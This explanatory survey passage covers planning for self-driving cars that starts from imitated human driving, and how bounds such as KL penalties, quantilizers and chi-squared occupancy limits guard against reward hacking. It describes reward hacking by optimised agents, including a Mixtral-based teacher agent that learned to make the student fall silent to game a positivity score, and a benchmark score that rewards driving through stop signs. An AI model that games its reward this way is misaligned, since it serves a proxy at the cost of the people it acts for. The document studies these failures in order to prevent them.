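Similar incidents had happened before. In May, Waymo paused freeway trips in several cities to improve how its cars respond to construction zones. In June, it recalled 3,871 automated driving systems because the software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving, according to a letter from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). The California department said the Highway 101 incident happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

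None of these reports gives a technical cause for the November incidents. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* repeats only the company's description of "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane. The cars may have failed to detect the closures, or detected them and planned badly, so the incidents are not evidence for or against any planning method.

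A scene can be rare for one driver and still come up often for a fleet. The November recalls appear to cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars, and the fleet had 11 closed-lane incidents in less than six weeks. Waymo also says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A fleet can have a good average and still fail repeatedly in one kind of scene, because that scene makes up so little of the total distance.

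On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for the closed-lane problem and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. This restriction doesn't rely on a car recognising that a scene is unfamiliar, but it rules out the freeway trips that would have gone well.

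## What staying close to demonstrated behaviour guarantees

Rhinehart and colleagues' planner relies on the idea that a plan is probably acceptable if experts often do something like it. Several researchers have tried to turn this idea into a guarantee by asking how much harm an optimised policy can do if it stays within a fixed distance of a base policy, meaning behaviour that people already trust. The answer depends on how they measure the distance, and on whether the base policy is the expert or only a network trained to imitate one.

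### From a penalised reward to the imitative planner

Let q(s) be the probability that the base policy produces trajectory s, and let R(s) be the trajectory's total reward. A designer who wants a high reward without straying far from q can look for the distribution p over trajectories that maximises

(average of R(s) under p) − λ × KL(p, q)

Here KL(p, q) is the average, under p, of log(p(s)/q(s)), and λ is the price of departing from q. To find the best p, define a new distribution

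p*(s) = q(s) × exp(R(s)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(s) = λ log(p*(s)/q(s)) + λ log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, the terms in q cancel and leave

λ log Z − λ × KL(p, p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is p = p*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes this proof. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

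Replacing R(s)/λ with the log goal likelihood gives the imitative planner. The exponential undoes the logarithm, so p* is proportional to the imitation prior multiplied by the goal likelihood, which is the planner's posterior. For a Gaussian goal, the log-likelihood −d²/(2ε) is a reward of −d²/2 divided by λ = ε. The tolerance ε, which Rhinehart and colleagues tuned by hand, is therefore the weight on the penalty for departing from the expert.

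The choice of λ greatly affects how often the best distribution cuts the corner. In the junction example, waiting gains 5 metres and cutting the corner gains 20. Suppose the base policy cuts the corner 1% of the time and otherwise waits, and the reward is one point per metre. The best distribution then cuts the corner about 4% of the time with λ = 10, 17% with λ = 5, and more than 99.99% with λ = 1.

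The derivation describes a policy that samples trajectories from p*. The imitative planner instead executes the most likely trajectory under p*, and this difference affects what can be proved about the planner.

### Sampling from the best fraction

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed another compromise between imitating and optimising, called a quantilizer. It ranks the base policy's possible plans by the proxy reward, keeps the best fraction f, and picks one of those at random, with the same relative probabilities as under the base policy. It imitates the base policy when f = 1, and as f approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring plan the base policy could produce.

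Discarding the other plans makes each remaining plan 1/f times as probable as before, so expected harm can rise by a factor of at most 1/f. Suppose one plan in a million causes a serious crash under the base policy, and the quantilizer samples from the top 1%, so f is 0.01. In the worst case, all the crashing plans are in that 1%, and the chance of a crash rises to 100 in a million, or one in 10,000. According to *New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way.

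A limit on KL divergence protects much less against rare harms than a limit on the largest probability ratio, because it restricts only the average log ratio. Sampling from the top 1% has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, but so does a policy that crashes 38% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the base policy.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, set out the assumptions behind Taylor's bound. Carey splits the true reward into the proxy and a hidden remainder that the designer left out. If the remainder can only subtract from the reward, and costs at most k on average in the demonstrations, then the quantilizer's average true reward is at least

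(average proxy reward in the best fraction) − k/f

Suppose the base policy's plans, on average, gain 5 metres and do hidden harm equivalent to 0.5 metres. Imitation then has an average score of 4.5. Sampling from the top 10% of plans can multiply the average harm by at most 10, so if those plans average a gain of 12 metres, the average score is at least 12 − 5 = 7. Sampling from the top 1% can multiply the harm by up to 100, so if those plans average 18 metres, the guarantee is only 18 − 50 = −32. A moderate fraction can therefore give a better guarantee than either extreme.

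The guarantee weakens if the hidden remainder can also be large and positive. For instance, one driver in 1,000 may stop at an accident and save a life. Stopping reduces progress, so a quantilizer that ranks plans by progress never does it. Carey proves that when hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately bad proxies. In the first, a car had to climb out of a valley to a finishing line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In the second, the proxy rewarded a one-legged hopper for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Policies trained only on the proxy hacked it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers earned a higher true reward than those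 policies every time.

The quantilizer that sampled from the top 1% did substantially better than plain imitation on the hopper task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the theory offered a guarantee. The quantilizers were networks trained on a limited number of recordings, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem covers.

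*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises broader objections. It is unclear where a trusted distribution would come from or how anyone would choose an acceptable level of risk. Reducing f may appear to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. A quantilizer also has no special reason to use the same rule in agents it builds. MIRI is more hopeful about this, because handing a task to a maximiser may be so unusual under the base policy that a quantilizer would rarely do it.

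For a car, repeated decisions are a more immediate problem. If the car samples from the top half of actions at each of 40 steps, the probability of a particular trajectory can rise by a factor of 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. Sampling once from the top half of whole four-second plans limits the factor to 2, but a trip contains many such plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. It applies to problems with finitely many states, so it would not directly suit a car, whose position and speed are continuous.

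The imitative planner has no bound like Taylor's. Carey points out that when actions vary continuously, choosing the single action with the highest weighted sum of reward and imitation can lead to unlimited losses. Any exact trajectory has zero probability under the demonstrations, so the demonstrations don't limit the harm it might do. This is a worst case, and in reality many neighbouring trajectories usually lead to the same crash. But the planner's search tends to find plans that the model scores too highly, so the missing guarantee also matters in practice.

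A quantilizing version would be easy to build because the flow can generate random trajectories. The planner could draw 1,000, rank them by goal likelihood and pick one of the best ten at random. Any harm would then be at most 100 times as likely as under the learned model. But the car would usually miss a goal that only one trajectory in 10,000 reaches.

### When the proxy tracks the true reward

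Taylor's bound holds however bad the proxy is. Laidlaw and colleagues obtained a different guarantee by assuming that the proxy is correlated with the true reward. The correlation, r, only has to hold over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and the proxy can be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy. This definition fits the cars that stopped on the on-ramp, because human drivers hardly ever stop there indefinitely.

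Their theorem measures distance by the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. Each state-action pair has a ratio, which is how often the new policy visits it divided by how often the base policy does. The divergence is the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1. If the new policy does only half of what the base policy does, but twice as often, the ratio is 2 for every pair it visits and the divergence is 1.

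Measure each policy's improvement over the base policy in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where χ² is the divergence. With r = 0.8, a divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 1, the square root is √0.36, or 0.6. This leaves 0.4, and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.5. The true reward has therefore risen by at least half a standard deviation.

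The proof separates the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a leftover error. Under the base policy, the error averages zero and has a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the average error by at most the error's standard deviation times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that must come from an increase in the true reward.

The bound gives the strongest guarantee when optimisation is moderate. Consider a one-off decision where the proxy follows a bell curve under the base policy and r is again 0.8. Sampling from the top half gives a proxy gain of 0.80 and a divergence of 1, so the true gain is at least 0.25. Sampling from the top 1% raises the proxy gain to 2.67, but the divergence rises to 99 and the bound falls to −4.1, so improvement is no longer guaranteed.

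The base policy has a bound of zero, so a policy that actually maximises the bound can't have a lower true reward than the base policy. But Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r between 0 and 1, some tasks have a better policy even though the bound never rises above zero. The theorem also gives no guarantee for a policy that does anything the base policy never does.

A harder problem is that no one can calculate r without knowing the true reward. People could score a sample of behaviour to estimate r, but the sample could miss rare disasters. Suppose a proxy matches the true reward perfectly except that it leaves out crashes, which happen in one step in a million and lower the true reward by 1,000 times its usual standard deviation. Crashes then account for half the variance in the true reward, and r is 0.71. A sample of 10,000 steps has only a 1% chance of containing a crash, so the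 estimate would almost certainly be 1, and the formula would then require no penalty for leaving the base policy.

### Similar actions can lead to different states

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². They could not calculate occupancy measures directly, so they trained a discriminator to tell the new policy's state-action pairs from the base policy's and used its output to estimate the ratios of the two policies' occupancy measures. For comparison, they trained policies with a penalty on differences in actions alone.

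The table shows the true reward in three of their tasks, where higher (less negative) is better. Both penalties use the chi-squared divergence.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on occupancy (states and actions) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
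| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the traffic task, either penalty prevented reward hacking and roughly halved the base policy's loss. In the pandemic task, the occupancy penalty improved only slightly on the base policy and left most of the possible gain unrealised.

The glucose task shows most clearly why the two penalties differ. The policy controls a simulated diabetes patient's insulin, and the proxy puts too much weight on the drug's cost. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the base policy, but the shortfall builds up and pushes the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range. The occupancy penalty detects this because it also compares the glucose levels that each policy leads to.

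For example, suppose a car has a 1% chance at each step of drifting out of its lane and not returning. Doubling that chance to 2% barely changes the action probabilities (the KL divergence is about 0.004 per step), but it raises the share of cars out of their lane after 40 steps from 33% to 55%. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that almost no penalty based on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

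One reason to prefer the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence is that it more heavily penalises large ratios between the new policy's probabilities and the base policy's. Suppose a faulty proxy gives a million points to an outcome that the base policy produces once in a billion trials. A new policy that produces it once in 1,000 trials gains about 1,000 points of average proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.013, while its chi-squared divergence is about 1,000.

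*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that KL penalties fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. One of its experiments added random error to the true value of each of up to 65,536 options, then picked the option with the highest total. Choosing from more options steadily raised the chosen option's true value when the errors followed a bell curve, but that value never rose significantly above zero when the errors were extremely heavy-tailed.

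The occupancy penalty can fail too. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) compared a safe policy, one that hacked the proxy, and one trained on the true reward in each of four small grid worlds. They tested whether any penalty strength would rank the last policy above the other two. In one grid world, where a robot should move diamonds but can flip a switch that makes the proxy give ten times as much reward for rocks, no strength worked in any of ten runs. In the most favourable grid world, at least one strength worked in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the divergence and on how the researchers added randomness to the policies.

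When the best policy is very different from the safe one, a penalty strong enough to rule out the hack also rules out the improvement. This doesn't contradict Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees only that the policy is no worse than the base policy. Opryshko and colleagues ranked finished policies instead of training new ones with the penalty. Their own method doesn't need a trusted policy, but it requires some initial data free of reward hacking.

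### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extended the theory by considering every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these rewards. If g is the proxy gain, the worst case is

true gain ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

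With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and g = 1, the second term is zero and the bound is 0.8, compared with 0.5 from the earlier formula. The new bound is higher because g² is subtracted from the divergence, to account for the part of the change in behaviour that produced the proxy gain. With g = 0.7, the two bounds are much closer, at about 0.13 for the new formula and 0.125 for the earlier one.

The new formula changes how the method chooses between policies, but it doesn't certify any additional policies as safe. Both bounds are above zero in exactly the same cases, when g is greater than √((1 − r²) × χ²).

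Liu and colleagues tested their approach on the same tasks as Laidlaw and colleagues. Their policies had better worst-case rewards and remained competitive on the true reward. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, they also sampled 1,000 possible reward functions at each of several correlations, and their main method had higher and steadier average rewards over a wide range of correlations. The worst-case comparison is less informative than it seems, because only the new method trains for that score. The comparison also excludes trajectories that reach state-action pairs the base policy never visited, though the paper separately reports how often each policy visits such pairs.

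Some of the improvement came from better measurement. Liu and colleagues found that the original method trained its discriminator too little, so its policies still went to places the base policy never did. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced these visits and improved the worst-case reward, without changing the objective.

They also point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer could not do in practice. For their own method, they chose the assumed correlation r by its worst-case reward, getting values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They acknowledge that it is unclear which worst case matters when nobody knows the real correlation.

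A variant of the method assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It finds the weights under which the policy would perform worst, so a designer can see which omission from the proxy would be most damaging. Its advantage shrinks if the true reward depends on other features.

### When the base policy is an imitation

All these bounds compare the optimised policy with the base policy. If the base policy is a network trained on demonstrations, the optimised policy can stay close to the network without staying close to the expert. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove this with a biased coin in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*.

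Suppose the expert's coin never lands heads, and the imitator's coin lands heads 1% of the time. The KL divergence of the expert from the imitator is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, so by this measure the imitator is very close to the expert. If the optimised policy uses the imitator's coin, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the expert is infinite because its coin sometimes lands heads and the expert's never does.

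Maximum-likelihood training can leave some probability on actions such as driving through a red light, and an optimiser can then increase it. Raising that probability from 1% to 10% adds only 0.14 nats to the divergence from the imitator.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that the problem is worst in new situations. It concerns an idealised imitator that reasons perfectly from its data, and the argument runs as follows:

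1. The imitator considers every computer program that could have produced the expert's behaviour. It gives short programs more weight, and each extra bit of length halves the weight.
2. Take any program that fits the recordings. Alter it so that it behaves the same until some event that has never happened before, then switches to a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward.
3. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the alteration is short. If it adds 20 bits, the altered program has about a millionth of the original's weight.
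4. Both programs make the same predictions until the event occurs, so no recording can reduce the altered program's share.
5. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives about a millionth of its probability to the reward-maximising plan. An optimiser can switch to that plan completely for a KL divergence of about 14.

This penalty applies only once, however long the optimiser then follows the plan. The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data makes the remaining unprecedented events harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one grows extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

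Another experiment tested for a similar effect in Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. An agent based on the model wrote the teacher's side of a conversation, and the unmodified model wrote the student's. A separate program scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and the agent's reward was the sum of these scores. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 for each conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments).

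The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student scored a neutral 0.5 and short exchanges left room for more exchanges. An agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. With a budget of 20, agents also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges.

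A budget of 10 allows an agent to always do something that the base model does in only one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 of the base model but was more than 10 away from the people whose writing the base model had learned from. GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, chose the base model's conversations over those of the 10-budget agents in 84.7% of comparisons, and over those of the 20-budget agents in 88.7%.

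Silence was about as common, or more common, in longer conversations with the same total budget, even though the budget per token was smaller. A limit that looks strict at each step can therefore be loose over a whole conversation, and the same would apply to a whole drive.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem relies on reward-maximising behaviour being simple to describe, but silence is simple for other reasons. Mixtral is also far from the idealised imitator. Still, the experiment shows that an optimiser can find a simple, unwanted habit to which the imitator gives some probability, and then keep to it while diverging little from the imitator.

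### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the expert and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. Suppose three models put the chance of staying in the lane at 100%, 90% and 80%, and the chance of crossing the line at 0%, 10% and 20%. The imitator then stays in the lane with 80% probability, crosses the line with 0% probability, and requests the expert's help with the remaining 20%.

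If the imitator's set of models includes a correct model of the expert, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the expert does. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the expert, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the expert. The set is very likely to include the correct model if the imitator considered it at the start and the threshold for discarding models is low enough. An earlier theorem shows that requests for help become rare over time.

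The method resembles the worst-case rule for ensembles that Filos and colleagues tested on roundabouts, but an ensemble of a few networks doesn't have the same guarantee. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the important possibilities. No one can compute the ideal version of the method, so Cohen and colleagues have no experiments on it. Having to ask for help would also seriously limit a driverless car in fast traffic.

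### Whether the results conflict

Taylor, Laidlaw and Liu compare an optimised policy with its base policy, while Cohen compares it with the expert whom the base policy imitates. Their results can therefore all be true of the same car, which could have a higher average true reward than the cloned driver it started from and still do something no human driver would do.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem also applies specifically to limits on KL divergence. Always choosing a plan that the imitator would choose one time in a million gives a KL divergence of only about 14, but a chi-squared divergence of about a million. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% would choose that plan at most one time in 10,000. Limits on probability ratios are therefore much harder to exploit in this way.

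These guarantees still depend on the imitator giving bad plans a very low probability. If a cloned driver has a 0.1% chance of driving straight over the island at its first roundabout, sampling from the top 1% could raise that chance to 10%, even if no expert has ever done it. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound has a similar weakness, because a correlation measured on familiar roads may not hold on a new kind of road.

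## Adding rewards to planners trained by imitation

Many later planners start from a model of expert driving but add a reward to it. Some apply the reward while the car generates a plan. This leaves the trained model unchanged, so an engineer can switch to a new goal at once. Others use the reward in a second round of training, in which the model generates plans and becomes more likely to produce ones that score well. This training must be repeated for each new goal.

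### How a diffusion planner makes a plan

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic data by removing the noise a little at a time. Janner and colleagues used one for planning in their 2022 system, Diffuser. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Diffusion Planner, a driving version trained on a million scenes from nuPlan.

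During training, the software mixes each recorded trajectory x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε

Here t is the noise level, and αₜ² + σₜ² = 1. At low levels, xₜ is almost the recorded trajectory, and at the highest level it is almost pure noise. The network receives xₜ, the noise level and the scene, and predicts x₀. Training reduces the squared error of this prediction.

At a fork, a diffusion model starts from nearly pure noise, so its first guess averages the left and right turns, as a cloned network's prediction can. After a few steps, the partly cleaned trajectory is closer to one turn, so the next guess moves further toward that turn, and the final plan follows one road. Zheng and colleagues removed the navigation route at a junction and ran the planner several times from the same position. It turned left in some runs and turned right or went straight in others.

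A guided planner also takes a cost into account, as follows:

1. Fill the car's trajectory for the next eight seconds with random numbers, and do the same for the ten nearest vehicles.
2. Use the network to predict the finished trajectories.
3. Calculate the cost of the car's predicted plan and how small changes to the plan would alter that cost.
4. Move the noisy trajectory part of the way towards the prediction, with an extra nudge in the direction that lowers the cost.
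5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at lower and lower noise levels, ten times in all.
6. Follow the start of the plan, then observe the scene and plan again.

If q is the distribution of expert trajectories and E is the cost, the nudges aim to draw plans from

p(x) ∝ q(x) × exp(−E(x))

Rhinehart and colleagues' planner strikes the same balance, but it searches for the single best plan, whereas a diffusion planner draws a sample. The sample follows the formula only approximately, because step 3 uses one predicted plan even though the noisy trajectory could still become many different plans. Early in denoising, that prediction may be an average of two turns, so its cost is not very informative.

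*GuidedWAM* (Su, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) guides models that use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion with simpler arithmetic. The network predicts a velocity v, and each step subtracts a small multiple of v from the noisy plan. Suppose one sideways coordinate is at 1.0 metres, the noise level is 0.5 and v is 1.6. The predicted finished value is 1.0 − 0.5 × 1.6, or 0.2 metres, and a step of size 0.1 moves the coordinate to 0.84 metres. If the plan runs too close to the right-hand edge of the road, the cost might lower v to 1.1. The same step then moves the coordinate to 0.89 metres, which is 5 centimetres further left, and the network makes its next prediction from there.

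### Guidance with hand-written costs

Zheng and colleagues wrote penalties for collisions, leaving the road, discomfort and missing a target speed. An engineer can add or remove any of them between drives. In one test with only the collision penalty, the car drove off the road to avoid a vehicle approaching from behind. With the penalty for leaving the road added, the car avoided the vehicle and stayed on the road.

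The comfort cost, as printed in the paper, is positive when the jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) is below the limit and zero when it is above, which would encourage rough driving. This is presumably a misprint, since the guided car in the paper's example drove more smoothly.

Zheng and colleagues showed guidance only in individual cases. Diffusion Planner's benchmark scores come from the unguided model, a gap that Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *G2DP*, set out to fill. Their planner has a second network that predicts how likely each 25-centimetre square of the map is to contain another road user at each tenth of a second. The cost of a square is

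0.95 × probability of occupancy + 0.05 × route cost

where the route cost is lower for squares near the route and ahead of the car. At each moment, the planner averages the 15 most expensive of the roughly 190 squares under the car, then adds up these averages over three seconds. It applies the nudges only in the later denoising steps, because the early ones settle the general shape of the plan.

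On interPlan, a closed-loop test that the planner was not trained for, guidance raised the collision-avoidance score by 10.15 points over the same planner without it. On a hard set of nuPlan scenes with reacting traffic, the guided planner scored 7.2 points higher than the best imitation planner. The first comparison is better evidence for guidance because the second is between different planners.

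The weights 0.95 and 0.05 are a hand-written trade-off between safety and progress. If the route cost runs from 0 to 1, the worst position for progress adds the same penalty as a 5.3-percentage-point increase in the chance of occupancy. Scores can depend heavily on such weights. The guided planner in *Safe and Stylized Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving via Diffusion Model* (2026) scored 91.83 on nuPlan when it adjusted its collision and speed weights to the situation, and 80.70 when they were fixed at 0.6 and 0.4. A better fixed pair might have narrowed the gap.

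Su and colleagues tested guidance on three published world action models, which learn to predict both the car's trajectory and what its camera will see next. They added a single penalty that applies when a corner of the car comes within half a metre of the road edge. On the hard scenes of NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans out of 100, this raised the three models' scores by 1.8, 1.8 and 3.6 points. Plans left the road less often, but a separate penalty for coming too close to other vehicles did not prevent collisions.

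One model did best with a nudge strength of around 4, while the other two needed about 0.05 and got worse at 0.20. In early runs without a firm limit on the nudges, some plans ended more than a kilometre from the road network. Each nudge took the plan further from anything in the training data, which made the network's next velocity larger and so allowed a larger nudge. Su and colleagues fixed this by measuring the network's velocity once, at the first guided step, and limiting every later nudge to a set fraction of that value.

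### Practising after imitation

Recordings contain few crashes or near misses, so imitation gives a policy little practice at avoiding them. The Waymo paper *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) proposed adding reinforcement learning to imitation for difficult scenes, and many research groups now train in these two stages.

*CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) builds a drive from half-second movements, each chosen from a list of 1,024. It first learns to predict an expert's choices, then trains with rewards in a learned simulator where the other vehicles react to it. The reward is −1 if there is a collision; otherwise, it is the car's progress as a fraction of the expert's, capped at 1.

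This reward ranks staying parked above crashing, but its penalty for crashing is small. A plan that makes full progress and has a 5% chance of crashing gets an average reward of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, the same as a perfectly safe plan that makes 90% of the progress.

Two other parts of the system limit the risk. A KL penalty discourages departures from the imitation policy, and a critic network predicts whether a proposed movement will lead to a collision in the next few seconds. If the critic predicts a collision, the planner proposes another movement, taking the rejected ones into account, up to five times.

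| Version | Collisions, Waymax | Progress, Waymax | Collisions, nuPlan | Progress, nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.34% | 95.77 | 2.63% | 92.31 |
| With reinforcement learning | 2.21% | 94.98 | 2.39% | 91.98 |
| With reinforcement learning and corrections | 1.68% | 94.23 | 2.04% | 91.49 |

Reinforcement learning alone cut collisions by 6% on Waymax and 9% on nuPlan. The full system, which also checked movements before carrying them out, cut them by 28% and 22%, so most of the improvement came from the checks. Simply drawing another movement after a rejection helped much less, probably because it was usually similar to the rejected one.

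The critic reintroduces a tradeoff between safety and progress. At a lower threshold for rejecting movements, it detected 93% of collisions instead of 74%, but about four in five of its warnings were false. Collisions on Waymax fell to 1.47%, but progress also fell, to 77.50. Guo and colleagues chose the threshold they considered the best balance.

Guo and colleagues' KL penalty is also weaker against rare behaviour than the one in the previous section, because it averages over the imitation policy's actions instead of the new policy's. If the new policy spends 10% of its time on something the imitation policy would do once in a million, the divergence is about 0.11 in their version and about 1.06 in the other.

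Racing engineers have a different reason to keep a policy close to its demonstrations. They want a simulated driver to test changes to a car, and a policy that sets fast laps by exploiting the simulator would not show what a professional driver would think of the car. In *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control*, Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues (2026) therefore set a minimum similarity to expert driving and maximise performance subject to it. The algorithm adjusts the weight on similarity during training, so engineers can choose how similar the driving must be without guessing a weight. Ju and colleagues report competitive lap times and driving close to the experts' in a detailed simulator.

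### A benchmark score as the reward

Designers who want a broader reward can take one from a benchmark. *FlowR2A* (2026), for example, uses the NAVSIM score both to build its reward and to evaluate the finished planner.

As *NAVSIM* (2024) explains, the benchmark takes real recorded scenes and gives the planner one chance to choose a four-second trajectory. A simulated car follows it while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

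NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. The whole score is zero if the car hits another road user or leaves the drivable area. EP is progress along the route, as a fraction of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC is 1 if the car never comes too close to a predicted collision, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable.

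The recorded human drivers score 94.8 out of 100. They never collide or leave the road in these scenes, and they lose almost all their points on progress, where they average 87.5% of the rule-based planner's. A planner that copied them perfectly could still raise its score by driving further in the same four seconds.

Suppose a car travelling at 5 metres per second is 8 metres from a stop sign on an empty road. One plan brakes gently and stops at the line. The other drives through at a steady speed and covers 20 metres, which is also what the rule-based planner would cover. Both plans are comfortable and hit nothing. The first has a progress of 0.4 and scores

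(5 × 0.4 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.75

The second scores 1, even though a good driver would stop, because the formula has no term for stop signs. The benchmark's designers acknowledge this omission.

The second version of the score includes two more rules as multipliers, for traffic lights and driving direction, and adds terms for lane keeping and a second kind of comfort. Stopping at the sign would then score 13/16, or about 0.81, and driving through would still score 1.

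In the new version, according to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), the score also waives a rule in any scene where the human driver broke it. If the human driver crossed into the opposite lane to pass the broken-down lorry, a planner could do the same without losing points for driving direction. But the waiver covers the whole scene, so a planner that crossed the line for no good reason would not lose those points either.

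Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SimWAM*, show what happens when a planner trained by imitation goes on to practise for a driving reward. Their planner is a world action model that learns from predicting future camera images but doesn't have to generate them while driving. In the second stage, it produces eight plans for each scene, and each plan's advantage is

(its reward − the average of the eight) / their standard deviation

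Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely. If seven plans get a reward of 0.9 and an eighth gets 0 because it collides, the seven each have an advantage of about 0.4 and the eighth has an advantage of about −2.6.

A penalty on the squared difference between the new policy's output and the original imitation policy's output keeps the new policy near the demonstrations. It applies at each step where the planner adds random variation. The penalty is a fifth as strong for differences along the road as for sideways differences, which leaves the policy freer to change its speed.

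| Version | No collision | On the road | Progress | Time to collision | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.6 | 98.0 | 84.0 | 95.8 | 90.3 |
| With reinforcement learning | 98.5 | 99.1 | 86.5 | 96.1 | 91.9 |
| The same, without the anchor | 94.7 | 94.4 | 85.1 | 87.5 | 84.3 |

The 1.6-point gain came mainly from making more progress and staying on the road, while the collision term did not improve. Zhao and colleagues say that the reward corrected overcautious driving, and their pictures show a car that had hesitated at a junction continuing along its route. Without the anchor, the policy became worse than the one it started from, even by the benchmark's own score. That looks like unstable training rather than reward hacking, which would have raised the score.

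Suppose a designer used the NAVSIM score as the reward in this method, and four of the eight plans stopped at the stop sign while the other four drove through. The plans that stopped would have an advantage of −1 and the others +1. The anchor would do little to keep the planner stopping, because the two groups differ only along the road, where the anchor is weakest.

### Gains that shrink in other tests

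Gains from reinforcement learning can be smaller on scenes the planner hasn't trained on. Zhao and colleagues also trained their planner on a Waymo dataset in which people had rated three possible trajectories for each scene from 0 to 10. A plan receives the rating of a trajectory it closely matches, and a lower score the further it is from that trajectory. On the scenes used for reinforcement learning, the planner's rating rose from 7.99 to 8.29, above the human driver's 8.13. On separate test scenes, it rose from 7.77 to 7.84, about a quarter as much. The comparison with the human driver used scenes the planner had trained on.

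Zhao and colleagues tested their model on the second version of NAVSIM only before reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether the gain from reinforcement learning would hold under the extra rules. Their tables do include another planner trained with reinforcement learning, ReCogDrive. On the first version of the benchmark, it beat DiffusionDrive, which scored lower on progress, by 90.8 to 88.1. It lost to DiffusionDrive on the second version, 83.6 to 84.5, and on the hard scenes, 25.7 to 27.5. This pattern would be expected if ReCogDrive had learned to satisfy the first version's scoring formula. But the two planners use different sensors and networks. ReCogDrive's score for staying on the road also differs more between the two versions than DiffusionDrive's does, so the tables may not describe exactly the same ReCogDrive model.

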